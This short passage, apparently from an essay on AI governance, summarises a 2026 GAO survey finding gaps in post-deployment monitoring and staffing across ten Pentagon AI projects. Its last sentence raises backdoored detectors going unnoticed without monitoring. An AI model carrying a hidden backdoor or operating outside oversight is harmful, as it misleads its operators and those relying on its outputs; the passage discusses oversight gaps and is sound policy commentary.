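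In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Pentagon guidance from 2021 encourages it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with that guidance. The office that helps to teach the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 300. But if nobody monitors a detector after deployment, its operators are likely to be the first to notice a backdoor, and they can report it only if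 they know whom to tell.
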